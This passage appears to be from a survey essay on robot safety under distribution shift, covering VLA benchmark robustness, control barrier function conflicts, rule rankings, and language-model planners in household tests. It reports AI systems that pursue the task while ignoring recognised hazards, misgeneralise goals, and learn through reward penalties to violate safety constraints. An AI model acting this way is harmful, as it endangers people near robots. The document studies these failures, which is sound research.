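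So the largest performance drops from 2025 don't describe the best current models. The gap between standard and altered tasks has narrowed, and its size now varies by model. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports 73.5% success with a changed starting pose, well above ABot-M0, but 41.5% with a moved camera, well below it. A model that fails one in thirty standard tasks and one in five altered ones is still far less reliable than a safety claim would require.

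Two features of LIBERO-Plus skew the comparison in opposite directions. Fei and colleagues removed variants that all or most of their models could solve, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of changes would be. But developers can now tune their models to it. *MemoryVLA++* (2026), for instance, reports 73.1% without varied training data and 82.7% with it, but these are the best results from tests repeated at intervals during training. Choosing a version by its benchmark score makes that score a little too high as an estimate for new conditions.

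### Tests outside LIBERO

There is much less evidence from physical robots, but it shows a similar pattern. *Juno* (2026) compares a new model with an existing one on a physical robot arm, with 20 attempts per condition. The testers first changed the background, then also the height at which the arm worked, and finally the objects as well. The existing model succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts under the original conditions and in none after any of the changes. The new model succeeded in 15 attempts with the changed background and in 14 under each of the two harder conditions. With only 20 attempts, a model that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of up to 14%, but the difference between the two models is too large to put down to chance.

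*HAF-VLA* (2026) reports tests of a humanoid on household tasks, scored by how much of each task it completed. Moving a table by 30 centimetres lowered π0.5's score by 30 percentage points and that of the paper's new model by 13.3. Putting an unfamiliar office chair near the humanoid's route lowered both models' scores by 26.7 points. People move furniture this much at home every day. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark that pairs familiar tasks with versions using new layouts or objects, also finds that policies generally do worse on the new versions. Because the paired tasks are otherwise comparable, it is easier to attribute the drop to the change itself.

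These tests all measure task success, not harm. When a chair lowers a humanoid's score, the score does not show whether the robot stopped, took a detour or knocked the chair over. An arm that closes its gripper on air may hurt nobody, but it could injure someone whose hand is there. Fan and colleagues found that failed episodes broke safety rules more often than successful ones, which gives some reason to expect more unsafe behaviour as success falls but does not show how much more.

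### Why high-scoring models fail

Models can succeed in training by relying on shortcuts, which are cues that happen to go with the right answer but aren't what the task is about. Training doesn't discourage a shortcut that always works on the training data. Jiang and colleagues mention an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. In LIBERO, a model can go to an object's usual position instead of looking for the object, and can infer the task from the look of the scene instead of reading the instruction. Liu and colleagues' original experiments hinted at this, since policies given the full meaning of the instructions did no better than policies given only task identifiers.

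The training data therefore do not determine which rule a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. Even models that differ only in the random numbers used to start training may diverge in this way. UniVLA and π0 illustrate how large such differences can be, although they also differ in design. Their standard LIBERO scores are one percentage point apart, but with a changed starting pose, UniVLA succeeds 50.3% of the time and π0 6.6%. With a moved camera, π0 does better, at 15.8% against 4.3%. Running more episodes of the standard test would measure the one-point difference more precisely, but would not show how the models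 differ under changed conditions.

A system can also learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues trained a video-game agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. This kind of failure is worrying for safety because a robot that keeps its skills can complete the wrong task, such as delivering the wrong object.

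The arm that fetched soup when told to fetch tomato sauce may have been repeating a memorised movement rather than pursuing the wrong goal. If it had learned to seek the soup, it should have followed the soup to a new position. Zhou and colleagues found that arms often reached for the old position instead, which fits memorised movement better. Knowing which of the two an arm has learned would help predict its next failure, but success rates alone can't show this.

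A robot's own errors can create a distribution shift even when its surroundings stay the same. A policy that imitates people learns from the states that people reached. A small mistake may put it in a state that no demonstration contains, where further mistakes are more likely. Suppose a policy takes a wrong action in 1 of 1,000 steps in familiar states, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If mistakes had no further consequences, it would average 0.1 wrong actions per episode. If the first mistake leads to unfamiliar states where every later action is wrong, the average rises to about 5.

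Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that imitation errors can add only so much to the expected cost of an episode. If a policy has error rate *ε* on the demonstrators' states, and an episode has *T* steps that each cost at most 1, imitation adds at most *T*²*ε*. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the added cost. This bound describes the worst case, and a policy that can recover from its mistakes will do much better.

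For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint speeds, the size of each error matters as well as the number of errors. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie showed in 2025 that a policy's error in operation, relative to its error on the demonstrations, can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances would die out on their own. The result applies to smooth policies without randomness or memory that learn only from expert demonstrations, and it can fail if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Many current VLA models fall outside these assumptions because they use random numbers or commit to several movements at once, but this doesn't guarantee that their errors stay small. The result helps explain why changing the starting pose is such a severe test, since the arm then begins the episode in a state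 that the demonstrations may not include.

### When a rare situation becomes common

A robot's failure rate can rise even if it behaves exactly as it did in the test, simply because difficult situations occur more often. Divide all situations into types. Let *pᵢ* be the share of test episodes that contain type *i*, *qᵢ* its share of episodes in use, and *fᵢ* the robot's failure rate in it. Then

failure rate in the test = Σ *pᵢfᵢ*

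failure rate in use = Σ *qᵢfᵢ* = Σ *pᵢ*(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*)*fᵢ*.

The second formula reweights the test results. Each type of situation counts *qᵢ*/*pᵢ* times as much as it did in the test.

Suppose the corridor robot's constraints conflict in 1 of 10,000 test episodes, and it mishandles half of those conflicts. These failures add 0.005 percentage points to its test failure rate, too little for an ordinary report to show. In a hospital where such conflicts occur on 1 of 100 trips, the same behaviour adds 0.5 percentage points, a hundred times as much. At 200 trips a day, the robot would mishandle one conflict a day on average.

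The test would probably not have revealed the problem. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one such conflict (1 − 0.9999^1000) and a 4.9% chance of containing one that the robot mishandles.

ABot-M0's 80% success rate on LIBERO-Plus, reported by Ma and colleagues, is an average over a particular mixture of changes, and it can shift substantially with a different mixture. In a workplace where only the lighting and background vary, in equal shares, the same model would succeed about 94% of the time. If half the episodes had a moved camera and the other half a changed starting pose, it would succeed 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about their own overall scores, which count every disturbance equally, although one robot may face mostly late commands and another mostly poor visibility.

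Reweighting requires testers to know how often each type of situation occurs in use and to have a good estimate of its failure rate. It also assumes that this rate stays the same within a type. If a type of situation never occurs in the test, *pᵢ* is zero and there are no results to reweight. Developers then have to find such situations another way, such as by searching a learned simulator, or hope to detect them during operation.

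### Do better scores predict better scores elsewhere?

Evidence from image models supports using in-distribution results as a guide to performance in other conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many models on familiar and shifted data, in tasks that included recognising everyday objects, classifying satellite images and wildlife photographs, and estimating the pose of objects in synthetic images. Models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, and the relationship was often close to a straight line. It held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. If it also holds for robots, developers who raise their robots' standard scores are also improving how those robots perform when conditions change.

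Models that score higher under standard conditions also tend to score higher when conditions change. The seven pairs of undisturbed and disturbed LIBERO-MOR scores in the table above have a correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The same model has the best score in both conditions, and the same model has the worst. For the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested, the correlation between standard LIBERO scores and overall LIBERO-Plus scores is about 0.84. These samples are small, and several of the ten models are closely related, but the correlations suggest that standard scores give some information about performance under changed conditions.

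But the correlation depends on the kind of change. It is only about 0.5 among the same ten models when only the starting pose changes. Miller and colleagues also found weaker relationships for some shifts, including certain artificial image distortions and a set of tissue images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can reverse, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on shifted data. Noisy training data combined with many input features irrelevant to the task can be enough to cause this. Robot training data may well have both problems, since demonstrators make mistakes and camera images contain a lot of irrelevant detail. A robot's errors can also carry it into unfamiliar states, which was not true of the systems that Miller and colleagues studied.

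The top scores on LIBERO are too close together to predict much. Jiang and colleagues examined claims that a new model had beaten the previous best on LIBERO. The published scores alone were enough to establish that the improvement was statistically significant for only 19.8% of these claims. When many models score between 95% and 99%, a small difference in rank may reflect only chance.

Even a perfect correlation would only rank the models, while a safety claim needs an upper limit on failures. π0.5 ranks first among the seven models in LIBERO-MOR on both measures, yet it still fails 37% of the disturbed episodes. To predict a failure rate from the correlation, developers must first fit the line by testing some models under the new conditions. They must then assume that their own model falls close to that line and that the conditions in service match the ones they tested.

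*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes attempts to bound the gap between familiar and shifted performance using the distance between the two distributions. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of situations. If a robot behaves the same way in the same situation, its failure rate cannot rise by more than this distance. In the hospital example the distance is 0.0099, so the failure rate can rise by at most 0.99 percentage points, whatever the robot does in a conflict. This limit is about a hundred times too loose to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 episodes, and calculating it requires knowing how often conflicts will occur.

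## What does a robot do when its constraints cannot all be met?

A robot whose constraints conflict still has to do something, because even standing still is an action. It follows a fallback that its designers chose or, if they chose none, does whatever its software happens to produce. A robot may complete thousands of ordinary trips without using its fallback.

### How a safety filter works

Many robots have a safety filter between the policy and the motors. It changes the policy's proposed action as little as needed to satisfy the safety constraints, which engineers often write as control barrier functions. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, give the standard definition. The designers choose a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative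 beyond it. For a robot that must stay half a metre from a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall minus 0.5. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number called the gain. With a gain of 1 per second, a robot with a margin of 0.5 metres may use it up at 0.5 metres per second at most. With 0.1 metres left, the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and with nothing left the robot may not go any closer. A robot that always obeys this condition can approach the limit but never cross it, as long as the designers' model of its motion is accurate.

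At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. For a robot that chooses only a speed *u*, the filter minimises (*u* − *u*ₚₒₗᵢ꜀ᵧ)² subject to all the barrier conditions and the motor limits. If the policy's proposal already satisfies them, the filter leaves it unchanged.

All of this requires the problem to have a solution. Cohen and colleagues call a set of conditions compatible in a given state if at least one action satisfies them all. They note that most theoretical results cover only one constraint at a time, although real machines usually have several.

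### The corridor in numbers

We can describe the robot caught between a person and a shelf with one coordinate. The robot is at position *x* and can roll forwards or backwards at up to 1 metre per second. Behind it, at position *p*, the person walks towards it at 0.8 metres per second. The shelf is at 3 metres, and the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from both the person and the shelf. For simplicity, we treat the robot and the person as points, assume the robot can change speed instantly and set the gain to 1.

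The margin to the person is *x* − *p* − 0.5, and it changes at the rate *u* − 0.8. The margin to the shelf is 2.5 − *x*, and it changes at the rate −*u*. The barrier conditions become

*u* ≥ 0.8 − (*x* − *p* − 0.5) for the person,

*u* ≤ 2.5 − *x* for the shelf.

When the person is at 1.0 metres and the robot is at 2.0, the robot must move at at least 0.3 and at most 0.5 metres per second. Half a second later, the person is at 1.4 metres and the robot, after averaging 0.4 metres per second, is at 2.2. Its speed must now be at least 0.5 and at most 0.3 metres per second. The robot could meet either condition alone, but no speed meets both.

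The robot is still 0.8 metres from both the person and the shelf, so it has not yet come too close to anything. The two conditions are compatible only if the margins add up to at least 0.8, and they always add up to 2 − *p*, so the conflict began when the person passed 1.2 metres. This sum does not depend on the robot's position, so the robot could not have delayed the conflict by driving differently within the corridor. It could only have avoided the conflict by staying out of the corridor or getting the person to stop.

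Keeping both clearances becomes physically impossible only when the person reaches 2.0 metres, one second after the conflict begins. A higher gain would delay the conflict. With a gain of 2, it would begin at 1.6 metres instead of 1.2, but no gain can postpone it beyond 2.0 metres.

### What different fallbacks do

If the designers provided no fallback, the optimisation software reports that it found no solution, and the robot's next move depends on how the rest of the program handles that report. The program might repeat the last command, pass on the policy's unfiltered proposal or stop the motors. Stopping can still leave the robot too close to the person. If the person keeps walking, a robot that stops at 2.2 metres will be only 0.2 metres from them 0.75 seconds later, even though it has 0.8 metres of free space in front of it.

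Designers can instead let the filter violate its conditions but penalise it for doing so. They give each condition a slack variable, which measures how far the action falls short of that condition, and add a penalty for slack to the quantity that the filter minimises. In the conflict above, a speed *u* between 0.3 and 0.5 falls short by 0.5 − *u* for the person and by *u* − 0.3 for the shelf. If the penalties are large, the policy's proposed action barely affects the result.

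With squared penalties, the filter minimises *w*₁(0.5 − *u*)² + *w*₂(*u* − 0.3)², where *w*₁ is the weight for the person and *w*₂ the weight for the shelf. The solution is a weighted average,

*u* = (0.5*w*₁ + 0.3*w*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂).

Equal weights give 0.4 metres per second, and weights of 9 to 1 in the person's favour give 0.48.

With linear penalties, the filter minimises *w*₁(0.5 − *u*) + *w*₂(*u* − 0.3). This is a straight line in *u*, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If *w*₁ is 1% larger than *w*₂, the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, and if *w*₂ is 1% larger, it moves at 0.3.

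The table shows where each fallback leaves the robot 0.75 seconds later, when the person reaches 2.0 metres, if the filter keeps recalculating the speed.

| Fallback | Speed at the conflict (m/s) | Later distance to person (m) | Later distance to shelf (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Squared penalties, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Squared penalties, 9 to 1 for the person | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
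| Linear penalties, slightly favouring the person | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Linear penalties, slightly favouring the shelf | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

A natural default is to penalise the square of each constraint violation equally. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the fallback for robots in a simulated warehouse, and lists priorities that favour people as a next step.

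With equal squared penalties, the robot in the corridor violates both barrier conditions, even though it could have satisfied one. Rousseas, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* that penalties can lead to small violations of many constraints when the robot could have satisfied most of them fully. They propose enforcing the hard constraints and choosing which soft ones to drop. Finding the largest set of constraints that can hold together is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Twenty soft constraints have more than a million combinations, so practical methods usually approximate the answer.

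Dropping constraints still requires a judgement about their importance. In the corridor, dropping either the person's clearance or the shelf's clearance leaves one constraint, so counting the remaining constraints cannot determine which to drop. Rousseas and colleagues also assume that the hard constraints never conflict. To use their method here, designers would have to declare in advance that the shelf's clearance is soft.

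### Why ordinary tests barely exercise the weights

Penalty weights have almost no effect while the constraints are compatible. In the earlier moment, with the person at 1.0 metres and the robot at 2.0, the speed limit is 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes 0.6, the filter returns 0.501 with a squared penalty weighted at 100 times the cost of changing the proposal, and 0.5001 with a weight of 1,000. The difference is less than a millimetre per second, whereas in the conflict the ratio of the weights can move the speed anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5.

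Two robots could differ only in these weights, with one favouring the person by 9 to 1 and the other favouring the shelf by the same ratio. They would behave almost identically on trips without a conflict, so an observer could not distinguish them even after a million such trips. The difference is a pair of numbers in the filter's code, unlike in the underspecified models that D'Amour and colleagues described. Engineers can read those numbers and calculate what each robot will do, or they can set up conflicts on purpose and watch.

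Wu and colleagues' simulations suggest that these rare moments can matter a great deal. Drones, carriers and other robots shared a warehouse with people who walked at up to 0.8 metres per second and ignored the robots. Without a filter, the robots violated a required distance in every episode, for an average of 551 to 754 of the 800 time steps. The filter reduced this average to between 6 and 48 steps, depending on the scenario, but 20% to 70% of episodes still contained a violation.

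Each of the 466 violations that Wu and colleagues traced began within a second after a conflict, although only 2–3% of all the robots' time steps had a conflict in the preceding second. The filter had made the robots much safer, and almost all the remaining violations involved conflicts. Most were shallow, with the deepest intrusion typically taking up 10–17% of the required distance. In more than half the cases, the robot was not moving towards the other party when the violation began.

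### Robots that stop for good

A robot can also satisfy every constraint and never finish its task. Engineers call this deadlock. Suppose the corridor is empty and the robot must come within 0.3 metres of the shelf to put a box on it. The shelf's barrier condition limits the robot's speed to 2.5 − *x*, so the robot slows down as it approaches. The distance left to the 2.5-metre mark halves roughly every 0.7 seconds, and the robot never gets past it. Two robots that meet in a narrow passage can block each other in a similar way if every move forward would break a constraint.

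Lyu and colleagues' scheme counts deadlock as a safe failure, so a robot that deadlocks can still have a good safety record. But deadlock can cause harm if the robot stops in the wrong place, such as in front of a fire door. It may also tempt operators to loosen the constraints or switch off the filter.

A cautious filter can stop robots from going where they are allowed to go. Wu and colleagues tried a filter that treated any unfamiliar robot model like the most restricted known one. Part of the warehouse floor was closed to ground robots but open to drones, and the cautious filter stopped unfamiliar drones there too. In every scenario, it led to fewer episodes with violations than the main filter did. But in the two scenarios with unfamiliar drones, the robots made only 65% and 91% as many deliveries as they did with the main filter.

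### Penalties during training

Designers can also try to teach the trade-off through reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to maximize reward. They reward the robot for completing tasks and penalize it for violating constraints. The relative weights of the rewards and penalties influence the policy's parameters during training, but nobody can tell by inspecting the finished policy what the robot will do in a conflict.

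Rare conflicts also have little influence on what the policy learns. Suppose a delivery adds 1 point, a violation subtracts 10, and conflicts occur on 1 trip in 1,000. A policy that violates a constraint in every conflict loses an average of 0.01 points per trip. A policy that avoids all conflicts by giving up 2% of its deliveries loses 0.02, so training would favour the policy that violates constraints.

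Wu and colleagues trained a policy with penalties of this kind while their filter was running. The policy steered the robots away from some conflicts, and the share of episodes with a violation fell from 20–70% to 11–65%. When they removed the filter, the policy violated a constraint in every episode. This is not a fair test of penalties alone, because the filter had corrected the policy's mistakes throughout training, but it does mean that the policy's good results with the filter did not carry over to the policy by itself.

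### Can designers rule out conflicts?

For some sets of constraints, engineers can prove that a conflict never arises. Cohen and colleagues did this for quantities that must stay between fixed lower and upper limits, such as a drone's height between floor and ceiling. Their proof requires that the controls can influence each quantity independently, and it ignores limits on motor strength. The corridor would fit this pattern if the person stood still, and the conditions would then be compatible whenever both margins were positive.

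Spiller, Isbono and Schitz (2025), in *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints*, accounted for motor limits and disturbances such as wind. They showed that two opposing limits stay compatible if the gain is high enough, the motors can overpower the disturbance, and the limits move together. In their example, an aircraft had to stay within a 20-metre altitude band that rose at 1 metre per second, in wind that could accelerate it by 5 metres per second squared. The gain had to be at least about 8.7. This result doesn't help the corridor robot, because the person moves and the shelf does not, so the space between them shrinks.

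Another approach merges all the constraints into one. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025) combined the margins to thousands of obstacle points into a single smooth function that stays close to the smallest margin. They tested it on a real drone indoors and outdoors, including with a policy meant to crash it. Avoiding obstacles could still conflict with keeping a minimum thrust, but only when the combined obstacle lay exactly in line with the drone's thrust. Harms and colleagues proved, for an idealised version, that these states are a negligible part of all possible states and that the drone can leave them at once by turning. The proof sets no limit on how fast the drone can turn, so a real drone could still be unable to meet both constraints near such a state.

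Merging would not help the corridor robot either. When its two margins are equal, any movement increases one by as much as it reduces the other, and the combined margin shrinks at 0.4 metres per second whatever the robot does.

Wu and colleagues proved that robot teams have unavoidable conflicts too. When two robots approach a third from opposite sides, the barrier for each pair requires that the middle robot be able to devote all its braking power to that pair, but it can't do this for both. A violation of the required distance can therefore be inevitable while all the margins are still positive. Designers can assume weaker brakes to leave a reserve, but any fixed reserve fails in a large enough team. If they assume only a quarter of each robot's braking power, a chain of six robots is enough for the reserve to fail.

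### A certificate for robot teams

When a filter finds no solution, engineers need to know which constraints are responsible and whether any joint action of the robots could have satisfied all the constraints. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) calculate a number, the feasibility reserve, that is negative exactly when no such action exists. Each constraint gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The reserve is the most that the motors can supply towards the weighted constraints minus what those constraints require, under the weights that make this difference smallest.

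At the corridor conflict, *u* must be at least 0.5 and −*u* must be at least −0.3. The least favourable weights are one half each, which makes the demand ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.3 = 0.1. The supply is zero because the robot's speed counts once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The reserve is therefore −0.1, and it would be the same for a faster robot. Half a second earlier it was +0.1. Sah and Keshavan show that changing the gain normally alters only the demand, while stronger motors alter only the supply, so engineers can use the calculation to decide which remedy is worth trying.

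The weights also show where the conflict is. In 52 conflicts from simulations with 6 to 16 robots, relaxing the constraint between the pair of robots that the calculation identified made the problem solvable 94% of the time. Choosing the closest pair instead, or using similar rules of thumb, worked only 4–6% of the time.

Sah and Keshavan then used the reserve to prevent conflicts. When each robot has its own filter, two robots must share the work of staying apart, usually equally. A robot surrounded by several others may be unable to do its half for all of them, even though its neighbours could do more. The new method recalculates the shares at each step to make the worst-placed robot's margin as large as possible.

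The researchers compared the methods on 320 simulated runs with 6 to 12 robots, half with identical robots and half with mixed fleets. The robots had to cross a small square to random goals, so they got in each other's way. With an equal split, at least one robot's filter had no solution at about 50% of time steps. The new method reduced this to 6.2% for mixed fleets and 6.0% for identical ones. In the mixed fleets, the number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 of 160 to 24.

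That is a large improvement, but 15% of the mixed-fleet runs still contained a violation. Better sharing probably can't remove many of the remaining conflicts, since a central filter that planned for all the robots together still found no solution at 5.6% of steps. The method also requires data on every robot's state and how it moves, and a central computer to calculate the shares and send them to the robots. The certificate covers only one instant. Sah and Keshavan tested the method only in simulation and did not address deadlock.

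### Ranking the rules in advance

If some conflicts are unavoidable, designers can decide beforehand which rule takes priority. In Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury must obey orders first and protect itself second. It is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool, but its makers have strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive. It ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two rules balance. The rules are nominally ranked but act like penalty weights, since a strict ranking would have made the robot fetch the selenium regardless of the damage to itself.

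Under a strict ranking, the robot compares its options on the most important rule first and uses a less important rule only to choose between options that tie on every rule above it, as in alphabetical order. In the corridor conflict, a robot that ranks the person above the shelf moves at 0.5 metres per second. A linear penalty that slightly favours the person gives the same speed, but a 1% error in a weight can reverse that choice, which cannot happen under a strict ranking.

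Planners have used this idea for more than a decade. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes how to find a path that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no path can satisfy all of it. In a later survey, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), each rule has a penalty for breaking it, and the planner minimises the penalties. The order in which a planner applies its criteria matters as much as the rules. The planner in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) considers only paths that complete the task, then picks the least unsafe, and the fastest if several are equally safe. Because completing the task comes first, it can choose a safer route but cannot reject the task as too dangerous.

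Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a more flexible system for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. A rule about collisions with people, for example, can measure the energy transferred to their bodies, so if a collision is unavoidable, the car tries to hit as slowly as possible. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking that may leave some rules unranked relative to each other. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more, B violates some higher-ranked rule more.

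Because every outcome has a score on every rule, a rulebook never returns "no solution" as the filter can. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility, since the car has to choose an outcome even when all of them are terrible. The rules need not all be ranked against each other, so a regulator can fix the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues proved that ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank or adding a rule at the bottom never reverses a preference that the rulebook had already settled.

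In one of their simulations, the car could not avoid hitting one of two vehicles, and which one it hit depended on how its rules were ranked. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When they gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the other vehicle at a higher speed. Both rulebooks worked as written, and deciding which is safer requires a moral judgement.

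### Where rankings fail

Strict rankings ignore how much harm violating each constraint would cause. Suppose the corridor robot puts the person's barrier condition above everything else and the person keeps walking. About 1.3 seconds after the conflict in the example, the robot drives into the shelf at 0.7 metres per second. The person is still 58 centimetres away, and the robot has not used up the clearance it was protecting. If the shelf holds glass bottles, the collision may be worse for the person than letting the robot come a little closer.

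A top-priority rule can also stop the robot from moving at all. If that rule is to minimise the probability of touching anyone, any movement near people raises the probability slightly, so the best option is never to move. The lower rules only break ties, and they have no effect because no other option scores as well as standing still. Designers can avoid this by treating all probabilities below some threshold as equal, but they then have to decide how much risk to ignore. Setting the threshold still means weighing safety against usefulness, though others can inspect the choice.

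Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, sort violations into levels, which makes ties common. They then combine the levels into one number, with the more important rule in the higher digits, so that an ordinary optimiser can search for the lowest number. With eight levels per rule, a planner could calculate 8 × (level for the person) + (level for the shelf). An option at level 2 for the person and level 7 for the shelf scores 23, which beats an option at levels 3 and 0, which scores 24. Halder and colleagues note that without such levels, there is in general no set of weights that reproduces a strict ranking.

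The right ranking of constraints can depend on the situation. Halder and colleagues describe a car behind a broken-down vehicle. A rule against leaving the lane would keep the car waiting indefinitely, so their preferred path crosses the line and returns. Writing an exception for every such case would require listing all the combinations, which they consider cumbersome and often impossible. They say penalty weights also depend heavily on the scenario. Rulebooks with an incomplete ranking avoid some premature decisions, but they can leave several options that the robot cannot compare, so something else has to choose between them.

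Even with a good ranking of rules, a robot needs a way to measure violations of each one. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited domain. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They put human safety first but considered the priorities between the other groups of rules open to debate, and argued that engineers should not settle the important ones without public discussion and regulation. A household robot may receive new rules every day in ordinary language, from people who have not said how to measure a violation or which rule comes first.

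## How do robots run by language models choose between the task and safety?

A language model that plans for a robot receives its rules as sentences, usually unranked. Its priorities depend on billions of parameters and on the wording of its input, so nobody can inspect them directly, as they could a safety filter's penalty weights. Researchers instead put the model in situations where the rules conflict and record which one it follows.

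### How a language model plans for a robot

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design that Figure and Google DeepMind use. A large language model, the orchestrator, receives a request and chooses steps such as "go to the kitchen". A VLA model, the executor, turns each step into movements.

Before each step, the orchestrator receives a description of the robot, the rules, the user's request, the available actions, a record of what it has done so far and often camera images. It writes out reasoning, which may not match what drives its choice, and names one action. The software carries out that action, adds the result to the record and runs the orchestrator again.

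Developers put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before any request. Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs told their model that it was an office robot with no arms. They added that everyone was very busy, so it should ask questions only if a task required it. One test required the robot to deliver butter and wait until the recipient confirmed taking it. Leaving busy people alone can conflict with checking that they have the butter, and the prompt did not rank the two.

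Developers can also collect the rules in one document. In 2025, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such documents, called robot constitutions, which are meant to guide a model's behaviour, along with a benchmark called ASIMOV. People can inspect and amend a constitution and specify which rule comes first. But the model still has to work out how a rule such as "avoid damaging property" applies to a particular shelf.

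ASIMOV and its successor mostly test whether a model can judge the danger in written scenarios, images or videos. Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafetyALFRED* that a model can pass such a test without being able to plan a response to the danger.

### Precautions at the right step

In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues had 16 models plan household tasks in a simulator, in 161 scenarios containing 388 safety risks. For each risk, they marked the step that triggers it and a condition that must hold before or after that step. For example, IS-Bench checks that a plate is clean before the robot puts an apple on it. A check of only the final state would miss the contamination if the robot put the apple on a stained plate and then wiped the plate. About a quarter of the risks need a precaution beforehand, and the rest need action afterwards, such as turning off the stove.

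The researchers tried three prompts. The first reminded the model in general terms to consider hazards, the second told it to list the risks before planning, and the third stated the exact safety conditions. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of tasks completed, and the second is the percentage completed with every triggered safety condition met.

| Model | General reminder | List risks first | Exact conditions |
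|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.2 / 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5 / 27.3 | 49.1 / 29.8 | 57.1 / 45.3 |

Prompting GPT-4o to list the risks first reduced its completed tasks by a third without increasing safe completions overall. Unsafe completions fell from 47.5% of tasks to 20.0%, while unfinished tasks rose from 18.7% to 46.2%. That may still be an improvement, depending on the state in which the robot leaves unfinished tasks, since a pan abandoned on a hot stove is also unsafe. The loss need not be this large, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about 4 percentage points of task success and gained 10 points of safe completions. Across all the models, the same prompt raised the share of safety conditions met by 9.3 points and lowered task success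 by 9.4.

With the general reminder, GPT-4o met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after a risky step but only 16.7% of those that applied before one. It met 94.1% of the conditions that applied before a risky step when the prompt stated them. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is noticing risks, because the stronger models could usually plan around a risk once told about it.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

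Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested separately whether a model recognizes a hazard and whether it acts on it. They placed six kinds of hazard, such as a phone in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife, in 30 simulated kitchens. They asked one copy of a model whether the scene contained a hazard. They gave a second copy the household task and asked for its next action, which had to remove the hazard. The second copy always received a correct record of the earlier steps, so poor planning could not keep it from reaching the hazard.

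Given a text description of the objects in view, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards but acted on only 60.1%. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B identified 60.8% and acted on 12.3%. With camera images alone, Gemini identified 52.5% and acted on 33.1%. To save money, the researchers ran Gemini on only 100 examples, or about 17 per kind of hazard, so its results for each kind are rough. It dealt with every fire hazard when it had the text description. It identified 76.5% of the hazards that could make someone fall or trip, but acted on only 11.8% of them.

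Torres-Fonseca and colleagues think the models put the task first. Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action in 80.7% of steps without a hazard, so it could plan, but it removed only 19.7% of hazards. Most of the models' wrong actions were steps towards the household goal.

Part of the gap may come from the test itself. A model asked whether a scene contains a hazard knows what to look for. The planning copy saw an example of hazard removal in its prompt, but to score, it had to remove the hazard immediately and label that as its purpose. A model that meant to take the phone out of the sink two steps later would have scored zero. The recognition scores may also overstate how well the models spot hazards, because nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none. A model that reports hazards this often will catch more real ones, though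 it also had to name the right hazard to score.

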